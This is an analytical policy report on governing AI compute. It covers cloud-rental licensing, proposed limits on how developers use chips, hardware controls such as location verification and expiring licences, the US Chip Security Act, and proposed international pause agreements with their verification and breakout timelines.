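A customer could try to stay below the threshold by using several clouds. If it divided the 69 million chip-hours equally among five providers, each would see just under 14 million and could reasonably ignore it. Heim and colleagues say large training runs need chips in the same place, which makes a single run hard to divide. But a developer could generate training data at one cloud and train on it at another. Only an authority that received reports from all five providers could calculate the customer's total use.

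Accounting also leaves out earlier training. If a developer downloads an existing model and trains it further, its bill covers only the additional training. The bill can therefore be small even when the model is very capable, and a licensing system that relied on billing alone would miss that model.

### American developers and companies that own their chips

Export law does not cover an American developer that rents chips in Virginia or Texas. Nothing leaves the country and no foreign customer gains access, so the Diffusion Rule, the November rule and the Remote Access Security Act would not apply. The 2024 proposal also concerned foreign customers. Yet most of the best-known AI developers are American, and a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if an American company trained it.

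Heim and colleagues suggest extending record-keeping and verification to American customers above the threshold for the most advanced models. Congress would probably have to pass a law to turn this into a full licensing system. Cloud companies could use the same measurements for American and foreign customers, but the government would need a different reason for refusing an American developer a licence. Export law lets it cite a foreign military threat, but for an American developer it would need a safety standard that a company could fail.

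Licensing rentals would still miss developers that own their data centres. Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside provider can cut off its access. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to computing power that a company supplies to itself, so that it can't avoid them by claiming to have no customers. In principle, that would solve the record-keeping problem, but the company would be reporting on its own projects and would be unlikely to deny itself computing power.

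The government could move the licence further up the supply chain. Meta buys chips from Nvidia, so a law could require a licence for large domestic sales. Google designs its own, so the law would have to cover Broadcom or TSMC, which help make them. Either licence would affect only future deliveries. A company could keep training models on the hundreds of thousands of chips it already had, unless the law also restricted how it used them.

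### AI Futures' limits on how companies use their chips

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes restrictions of that kind. They would apply to the developer whether it rents or owns its chips. The group, which forecasts AI development, was responding to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of development. It calls its proposals tentative and says it developed them in less than a week.

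The simplest option is a temporary pause on training new models. Companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, which would still earn them money, and would have to leave any spare capacity idle. The AI Futures Project admits that companies might generate training data in advance to use after the pause, and that their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

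The second option would let some development continue. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish its safety code and results, with limited exceptions. It would then have little reason to pass off commercial work as safety research, because it would pay for the computing power and its competitors would share the benefit. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

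Outside auditors with wide access to the company would check the shares. A cloud provider could help them check rented chips, but it could not always tell what the chips were being used for. For example, if a developer sold access to its model to another company, which used the model to write training data and sent the data back, the provider would see ordinary customer traffic. The AI Futures Project would therefore also forbid developers from buying data generated by outside AI systems or training on their customers' data.

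A percentage may be a loose limit for a very large company. For a developer with a million H100s, 5% is 50,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days at the useful speed in the earlier calculation. A company could also double the computing power it is allowed to use for development by doubling its total number of chips. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure how capable the models are and adjust the shares, which would address these problems if officials acted quickly enough.

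The third option would replace the compute shares with a delay. Developers could use AI systems to help with AI research only if those systems had finished training at least nine months earlier. According to the group's modelling, the delay would slow progress less than the shares at first, but more at higher levels of capability, when the group expects the danger to be greater. Auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research.

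Finally, the government could limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit. The group's illustrative figure is about 1% a month for each of three companies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe reaches 40% after about 17 months:

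1 − 0.97^17 ≈ 0.40

The AI Futures Project calls this threshold "enormously high" and proposes it only because, in the same example, the group puts the risk of an unrestricted race at 75%. It considers this option the best if the government carries it out well, since a company could earn the right to move faster by becoming safer. But nobody has a tested method for estimating such a risk to within a percentage point, and companies would press the assessors for lower estimates. The compute shares are cruder, but auditors could check them by counting chips.

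### Customer privacy

Licensing cloud rentals requires companies to disclose what they are doing with their computers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of government overreach, but answer that the scheme needs to cover only a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect personal data much more strictly than data about businesses. The measurements above support them, since a customer would have to run about 1,600 H100s continuously for a year to use 14 million chip-hours. A threshold at that level would exempt almost every individual, university group and small business.

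A company can still have good reasons for secrecy, because a competitor could use the size and timing of a training run to predict when a new model will appear. The November rule adds to this risk. BIS expects the seller of the hardware to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia could learn who rents from the cloud companies it supplies, including developers that are moving to a competitor's chips. If cloud companies reported directly to the government instead, Nvidia wouldn't see this information, but officials would have more data to guard.

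Foreign customers also have reason to object, because American officials could see their records. A European ministry may prefer a less capable European cloud to an American one that reports on it. Heim and colleagues recognise that oversight could hurt American providers' sales to foreign public bodies, and suggest that industry privacy standards might help maintain trust.

### Licences as bargaining leverage

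A government that can block chip exports can also demand something in return for allowing them. The Diffusion Rule did this openly by letting countries outside the 18 allies double their national caps if they signed an agreement with Washington on security and technology. Defenders could call that a fair exchange, because the United States would get protection against smuggling. The H200 sales to China are harder to defend this way, because the government's share of the proceeds does not reduce the security risk of the chips.

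Allies also suffer from rules that have little to do with them. Under the November rule, foundries need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer has the right status. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot get "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Even an Israeli company with a perfect record might have to wait for BIS approval.

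The AI Futures Project's compute shares are less open to this kind of pressure, because the same percentage applies to every leading company and officials can't use it to punish one they dislike. Published thresholds, automatic approval below them and a deadline for decisions above them could make export licensing less open to it too. BIS would have to give up some discretion, including its ability to refuse a suspicious buyer that meets every written condition.

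The Remote Access Security Act does not require such limits. Its test covers risks to foreign policy as well as national security, and almost any disagreement with an ally could count as a foreign-policy risk. Congress could remove foreign policy from the test and require BIS to explain each refusal. Even then, BIS could rely on secret intelligence that the buyer has no chance to answer.

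## The case for building limits into the chips

A supplier's contract or a government's licence does little to control a chip once a smuggler has it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on how smuggling usually works. A shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, so the seller has nobody to sue. Some of these shipments contain 10,000 chips.

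Supporters of hardware limits want the restriction built into the chip, so that it binds every later owner and the supplier cannot drop it. A chip could show roughly where it is, stop working unless someone renews its licence, connect at full speed only to a fixed group of other chips, or start a large training run only after several parties approve it. In December 2026 Nvidia offered software that reports a chip's location, but nobody sold a chip with any of the other three controls.

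### Location verification by signal delay

GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake. Grunewald instead describes a method of locating chips based on signal delay.

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies, using a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took.
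4. Officials work out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Slow equipment or an indirect cable route can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, in case part of the route is not fibre. The limit would then be 1,500 km.

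Either figure is good enough for a server in Kuala Lumpur, which is more than 1,500 km from mainland China. Bangkok is harder because the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only about 830 km away. A server in Bangkok would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out Yunnan, even at fibre speed. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

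The method looks cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers estimate that the necessary update to Nvidia's firmware (the low-level code on the chip) might cost less than $1 million. They also expect a worldwide system to need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google, so a regulator might not need new servers.

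A failed check gives investigators a reason to look for the chip, but the chip keeps working, and they may find only a bad connection. The result also depends on the security of the chip's secret key and on whoever runs the servers. If Nvidia runs them, BIS has to trust Nvidia's measurements. Like Nvidia's site inspections, the method cannot detect remote access.

### Operating licences that expire

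If chips needed a current licence to run, a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence expired, even if nobody found it. In *Part II* of a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that modified firmware could make existing chips depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

Suppose a chip needs a valid licence to run, and each licence lasts 90 days. The issuer digitally signs the licence for one particular chip, and the chip's firmware checks the signature and the date. The owner has to request a new licence before the old one runs out, and the issuer could first require evidence from auditors that the owner had used the chip within the rules.

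A thief could still use the chips until their licences expired. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would complete about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or about a third as many in 30 days. Shorter licences leave less time for misuse, but they also give an honest owner less time to fix a problem with renewal. A fault in the issuer's computers could also shut down chips that are being used lawfully, such as a hospital's.

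Some of the technology already exists. Many chips have Secure Boot, which lets them run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a regulator would need Nvidia's help to add licences to Nvidia chips. Some chips also reject older versions of the firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that Secure Boot does not fully resist physical attack, so someone with physical access to the chip might be able to bypass the licence. The chip would also need a reliable clock.

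### Limits on linking chips into clusters

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data. A cluster limit would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others. Running existing models would suffer less, since each group could serve its own users. (An inference-only chip would restrict training more directly.)

A group of 512 H100s working at the same useful speed would need about 15 years to complete 10^26 operations. But 512 B300s, with about 3.4 times the TPP, might need only four and a half years, so officials would have to reduce the permitted group size as chips improved.

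Nvidia has already sold chips with slower connections, including the A800 and H800, and the draft US export rules of March 2026 had an anti-clustering condition. A stricter idea, which exists only as a design, is to let chips connect at full speed only within a fixed group. The manufacturer could set the groups at the factory, or an outside authority could hold the key needed to form a larger one. Chips in a group without permission to grow would still work.

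Petrie and Aarne would put the control on the data path between chips, possibly by modifying the network card. They think an outside company might be able to build such a card without Nvidia's help. The main weakness of any cluster limit is that it would give developers a strong incentive to find ways to train over slower connections.

### Approval by several parties

An operating licence or a cluster limit built into a chip would still apply after the chip is resold. But if Nvidia alone holds the keys, it can remove either restriction by signing new firmware. Dividing control among several keyholders would prevent Nvidia from doing this on its own.

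Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept a change to its rules only if enough previously named keyholders have signed it. The same check could apply to a training run. A developer would state its size, each keyholder would decide whether to sign, and the chips would start the run only once they had enough signatures.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each has a 10% chance of being unable to sign a legitimate request. If all five must sign, the request succeeds only 59% of the time:

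0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

If any three of the five keyholders can approve a run, approval succeeds about 99% of the time. If each keyholder has a 1% chance of having its key stolen, the chance that a thief can approve a run is about 5% when one key is enough and about 0.001% when three are required. These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently, which may be untrue if they use the same software or answer to the same government.

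The table shows how these controls differ.

| Mechanism | Who holds the keys? | What happens on failure? | How ready was it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The manufacturer installs the chip's identity key; the server operator controls the measurement | Someone investigates, but the chip keeps working | Prototype on H100s; Nvidia also offers software that reports location |
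| Expiring licence | The manufacturer or a regulator | The chip stops | Design, partly based on existing security features |
| Cluster limit | The manufacturer or an outside authority | The chip works, but only within its group | Design for fixed groups; chips with slower links have been on sale |
| Approval by several parties | Several organisations, with a minimum number of signatures | The run does not start | Design |

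### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne's larger proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would combine several of these controls. A "Guarantee Processor" beside or inside the AI chip would monitor the chip's work and check it against the current rules. A "Secure Enclosure" around the hardware would protect it from tampering. Because the processor does the checking, a developer could prove that it had obeyed a limit without showing an auditor its model.

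If a developer only has to prove what it did in the past, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody can secretly alter a large number of chips. If the developer is making a promise about the future, the enclosure has to do more, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break it open. For this case, Petrie and Aarne propose that the enclosure permanently disable the chip before an intruder can remove the limit.

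They want the whole system to be open source, so that outsiders can look for hidden means of surveillance or control. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1% or 2% would be acceptable in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% only with high-level support.

The timetable is a serious problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the older ones in the most advanced AI work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would therefore finish 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between about mid-2030 and late 2034. But Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready by 2027, because developers may still be using data centres built in the late 2020s when much more dangerous AI arrives.

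Some options would be faster to introduce but less secure. A separate device could plug into an existing server, but an attacker could remove it more easily than a built-in one. Firmware would be faster still, but it depends on the protection the chip already has. Software would be the quickest. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing software that uses security features in existing processors to produce a credible record of how a model was trained. Such a record might help an auditor, but it would not stop a training run.

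### The Compute Pause Button

Hardware cannot determine how much computing power is dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a wider scheme for determining this, called a Compute Pause Button, which would prevent anyone in the world from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

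The scheme has three parts. Technical controls would include expiring licences, fixed groups of chips and caps on the number of operations. Registers and customer checks would trace chips and their users. Export controls would limit who could get chips, and production quotas would limit how many chips factories could make. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the parts to the legs of a tripod because the scheme would fail if any one were missing.

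A cap on operations shows why they don't rely on chips alone. One cap they mention is 10^25 operations, which 10,000 H100s could reach in about 29 days at the useful speed assumed above, with each chip performing only 10^21. A lifetime cap on each chip low enough to stop that run would also stop a chip that had answered ordinary customers' questions for a month. The cap has to apply to the whole run, so the chips need a secure way to add up their operations. Petrie and Aarne describe a method of counting operations across many chips, but nobody has deployed it.

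The limit would also have to fall as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower it when tests show this has happened. Officials could not lower a limit permanently built into chips already sold. If the limit can be updated remotely, whoever holds the update keys can also raise it, so a hardware limit still depends on an institution that people trust to set it.

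Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those involving new hardware, are not ready to deploy, and they do not assume that governments are willing to use them. They claim that credible points of control exist and that work should start before a crisis.

### How Nvidia's optional software became a condition of sale

Location software has moved fastest, and Nvidia's customers have gradually lost the choice of whether to use it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring service it called "opt-in" and "customer-installed". An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers (TRT World, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an operator with something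 to hide could decline to install the software.

The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, a small program on the customer's server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud but cannot change how they are set up. The program can also request measurements of a chip's configuration, which the chip signs with a built-in key and Nvidia compares with the expected values. This check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the older H100 and H200 but not authenticate them, though the demonstration on H100s suggests that the hardware is not the obstacle.

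In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the service was otherwise still voluntary. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at the Nvidia reseller International Computer Concepts, as saying that if the tool helped customers get approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

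Compulsory enrolment also makes a missing location report more informative. When the software is optional, a chip that never reports its location might belong to a smuggler or to an owner who values privacy. If every foreign neocloud has to use the software, a missing report is a reason to investigate.

Like the 51% condition, the requirement binds Nvidia's customers but not Nvidia. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for refusing. Only a law could stop Nvidia from dropping the requirement if it reduced its sales too much.

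### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on such a law, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The original text, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), argued that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. For example, BIS might be more willing to grant a licence to a Malaysian cloud company that could prove where its chips were.

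Industry groups opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that its tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Less than three weeks later, the company made its own tracking software compulsory, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is still uncertain how well the method would work on millions of chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, complains that the trade groups want proof at a global scale before they will accept any deployment.

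The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce would have a year, instead of the original 180 days, to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. Within the same year, it would have to make companies report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm.

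That version of the bill does not require a limit built into the chip. Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists legal attestations as another possibility. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's text does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and lets Commerce waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. Rehman also worries that inspections at regular intervals would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

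Commerce would have two years to study more advanced mechanisms and could require them within another two, or decide not to require them. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by the end of 2027, but chips might not need the more advanced mechanisms until the end of 2030.

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding chip-security provisions to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. She reports that the Act changed little in negotiations and would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. It was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence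 bill every year for half a century.

### The dispute over remote shut-off

China objected to these plans before any of them took effect. At the end of July 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed that, according to American experts, Nvidia's chips could reveal their location and "remotely shut down the technology". This claim went beyond what anyone had shown the chips could do. But *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) confirms that Washington was exploring location tracking, and Reuters had reported earlier that year that Foster planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Chinese buyers therefore had some reason to worry about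 future chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued that they never should. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. If a government could switch them off, a hacker who found the same control might too. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the mere existence of that access undermined users' trust.

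Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may buy from Huawei if they distrust American chips. That doesn't make the security argument wrong. A control that can stop millions of chips would attract attackers, and even a small error in it could do a lot of damage.

Transformer sets out the reply that checking a chip's location doesn't require the ability to switch it off. The chip answers a message from a server and keeps working, and the server receives neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing. Nvidia's own software supports this reply, because the company designed it to read information without changing anything on the chip. Tracking does not let Washington turn off data centres, though customers may still dislike being tracked.

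Expiring licences are different, because the chip is supposed to stop when nobody renews them. Their defenders can say that the owner would know about the control in advance, so it would not be a secret backdoor. But Nvidia's objection covers more than secrecy, because the issuer could still shut down a customer by not renewing its licence, perhaps during a trade dispute. Requiring signatures from several parties would make such abuse harder, and open-source designs would help outsiders find mistakes. Even with both, a flaw in the shared design could still disable every chip at once.

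## The case for an agreement among states

If the United States blocks a sale, the buyer can look for a supplier in another country. If it finds none, it has a reason to help build one, as China has been doing. Supporters of an international agreement therefore argue that one country's controls mainly move supply elsewhere, and that the governments hosting the chip industry must commit jointly to binding controls. Some think the agreement has to start with the United States and China.

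The United States has already faced this problem with lithography. In October 2022 it restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China, but Chinese factories could still buy older lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon. After months of negotiation, the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own licensing rules in 2023. The three governments never published a joint agreement, and each can still change its own rules.

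Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that people will get round any single point of control. It suggests combining limits on training compute with checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud and what they ask the models to do. These measures would work only if alliances bound the countries applying them.

A country that wants to slow its own developers faces the same difficulty. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company or country that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. For this reason, the 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

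### Three proposed agreements

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries have given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and in return can get help with civilian nuclear power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for advanced chips, called the Secure Chips Agreement. Each member would regulate its leading AI developers, perhaps by requiring risk assessments and official approval in advance. A new International AI Agency would certify these national rules, a role Belfield compares to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Members would supply one another with advanced chips, and countries without certified rules could not import them.

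AI development would continue under this plan, and Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs as a joint project. A country that imports all its chips would have a strong reason to join, but China would have less reason because it makes some of its own.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, want a halt instead. In 2025 they drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP and could not carry out any above 10^24, which is about three times the 3 × 10^23 or so that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

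Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a registered site that inspectors could monitor. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ban:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

The MIRI researchers would also restrict research into better training methods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a compute cap isn't enough by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models that stayed under the cap.

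The coalition would also monitor chip factories. *Article VI*, a commentary on this part of the plan from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this is feasible because most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. If a country broke the rules or stayed outside the coalition and built dangerous AI, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force.

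In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, described the plan in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Training of new frontier models would stop for about ten years, while companies and the public kept using approved models. Holliday says the group studied only the case in which the United States and China each want a pause if they can be confident that the other is pausing too.

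| | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | States with certified rules for AI developers | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States and China, and other states if possible |
| What do they limit? | Chip exports to outsiders | Training runs, some research, and unmonitored chips and factories | Chips that can train frontier models |
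| Who inspects? | An International AI Agency | An international technical body | Each side must be able to verify the other's pause |
| What happens on breach? | The state loses its chip imports | Sanctions, and possibly sabotage or force | The other side can resume training |

### How an inference-only chip would differ

During inference, when a model answers a question, the chip passes the input through the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) without changing them. In training, the chip also compares the output with the desired result, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. As a rule of thumb, each piece of text takes about two operations per weight in inference and six in training. A training chip must also keep intermediate results in memory and exchange corrections with thousands of other chips.

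Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in the others. It could also be limited to running models that had passed a safety standard.

The strictest version builds one approved model's weights into the chip's circuits, so nobody can load a different model. Engineers are already working on this idea for reasons unrelated to a pause. The chip company Taalas makes such hardware and claims it can switch to a new model by changing two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers, and ship cards about two months after receiving the weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutions including the chip company Cambricon, describes a design that uses the same principle to save energy.

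Such chips have sold poorly to date because a better model soon makes them obsolete. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen expect a pause to make the chips more attractive, because the approved models would stay current for years.

A chip designed to be good at inference would offer much less protection than one designed to be unable to train models. Inference and training both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so an engineer could probably program many inference chips to train a model slowly. To prevent this, the designer has to remove something that training needs, such as the ability to change the weights or to exchange data quickly with other chips. Inspectors would then have to check that the factory had built the approved design.

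Modern training also includes much inference. A developer may have a model write thousands of answers to a problem, score them, and adjust the weights to favour the best ones. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, stresses that the consequences of growing inference compute depend on whether developers use it to serve customers or for this kind of training. If a run needs 100,000 chips and writing answers takes 80% of the work, a cheater with enough programmable inference chips might need only 20,000 hidden training chips. Chips with built-in weights would make this harder, because they would keep running the old version of the model.

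None of this helps if a dangerous model already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments would then have to focus on inference, and that limits on training would matter less. An inference-only chip would run a dangerous model just as well as a safe one. The hardwired pause therefore relies on whoever approves the models, who would be as uncertain about a model's behaviour as any other regulator.

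### Registering and watching existing chips

The replacement chips would take time to arrive, and developers already own millions of chips that can train AI models. Fithian says governments would have to find and register the vast majority of them. He expects ordinary business records to help, since manufacturers record what they make and sell, and companies that buy expensive equipment declare it to reduce their taxes. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived.

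These records are most useful for honest owners, because the trail ends when a smuggler's shell company disappears. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that a pause might fail without a complete enough census.

Their main argument is that a violation would have to be very large to matter. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in late 2026. Anyone who wanted to go significantly further would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince inspectors that they were doing something else. A person training a small model on one computer might go unnoticed, but wouldn't advance the frontier.

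The comparison with total supply is less reassuring. If the 100,000 chips were Nvidia B200s, they had about the same TPP as 227,000 H100s:

100,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 227,000

Epoch AI put the world's AI compute at about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run like Astra's would use a little over 1% of it. A census that found 99% of the chips could still miss almost enough for a secret run on that scale. But one group would have to acquire most of the missing chips, connect them and supply the site with electricity. That would give intelligence agencies more to look for than a gap in a register. Better training methods would reduce the number of chips the group needed, and Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the length of a workable pause depends on how fast that number falls.

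### Whether inspectors could tell that a data centre is not training

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two technical checks. In sampled recomputation, an inspector picks recorded answers at random, runs the same questions through the approved model and compares the results. A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove mathematically that the answers came from the approved model without revealing the model or the customer's data.

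Sampling can be efficient. If 1% of the recorded jobs are false, and an inspector checks 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

But an operator can hide training jobs by leaving them out of the records. Lui therefore includes measures to account for undeclared computation. An inspector could, for example, compare the number of recorded answers with the number the chips should have produced in that time, and ask about any large gap.

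*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a cruder check on the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Governments could replace them with cables that carry 100 megabytes a second, or attach simple devices to verify that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second. The table gives the time needed to send one full set of corrections between racks when training a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight.

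| Link speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 5 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |

Text needs far less capacity. In late 2025, Google had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s and processed 480 trillion pieces of text a month. With 100 H100s to a rack, that is about 6,000 pieces a second per rack, or roughly 25 kilobytes at four bytes each. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second per rack would be enough for a text chatbot, but not for many image or video services. Developers could still compress the corrections or send them less often.

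These checks work only at sites the inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that checks on declared chips cannot stop a secret data centre from developing new methods and training models with them. Preventing approved models from helping with forbidden research would be even harder. Inspectors would have to scan users' questions and the models' answers, and they would have to cover almost every cluster to be confident, because this research can run on relatively few chips.

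Lui advises against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only checks, but doesn't dismiss them. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which would allow some training to continue but is probably harder. The hardwired pause would also need some verification of training. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest international "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work, and somebody would have to check that none of this work became a frontier training run.

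Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. Governments could begin with chip registers and site visits while engineers work on the other tools. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, so governments would still need outsiders to do the checking. The UN brief also recommends protecting whistleblowers, who could reveal a secret site where no cable device would be installed.

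### How much time a country would have to respond

A government might tolerate imperfect inspections if it could catch up after discovering that the other side had cheated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower makes most of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe during a pause but have to pay for monitoring.

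Gan assumes that the countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. After t months, they have

K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/6)

More computing power lets a secret project advance faster, because research capacity grows with the square root of compute. By month 18.9, each country has nearly nine times its starting compute and three times its starting research capacity. The follower could then catch up in less than seven months. The monitoring needed to deter a secret project would burden one of the countries more than the pause benefits it, so voluntary cooperation would no longer be stable.

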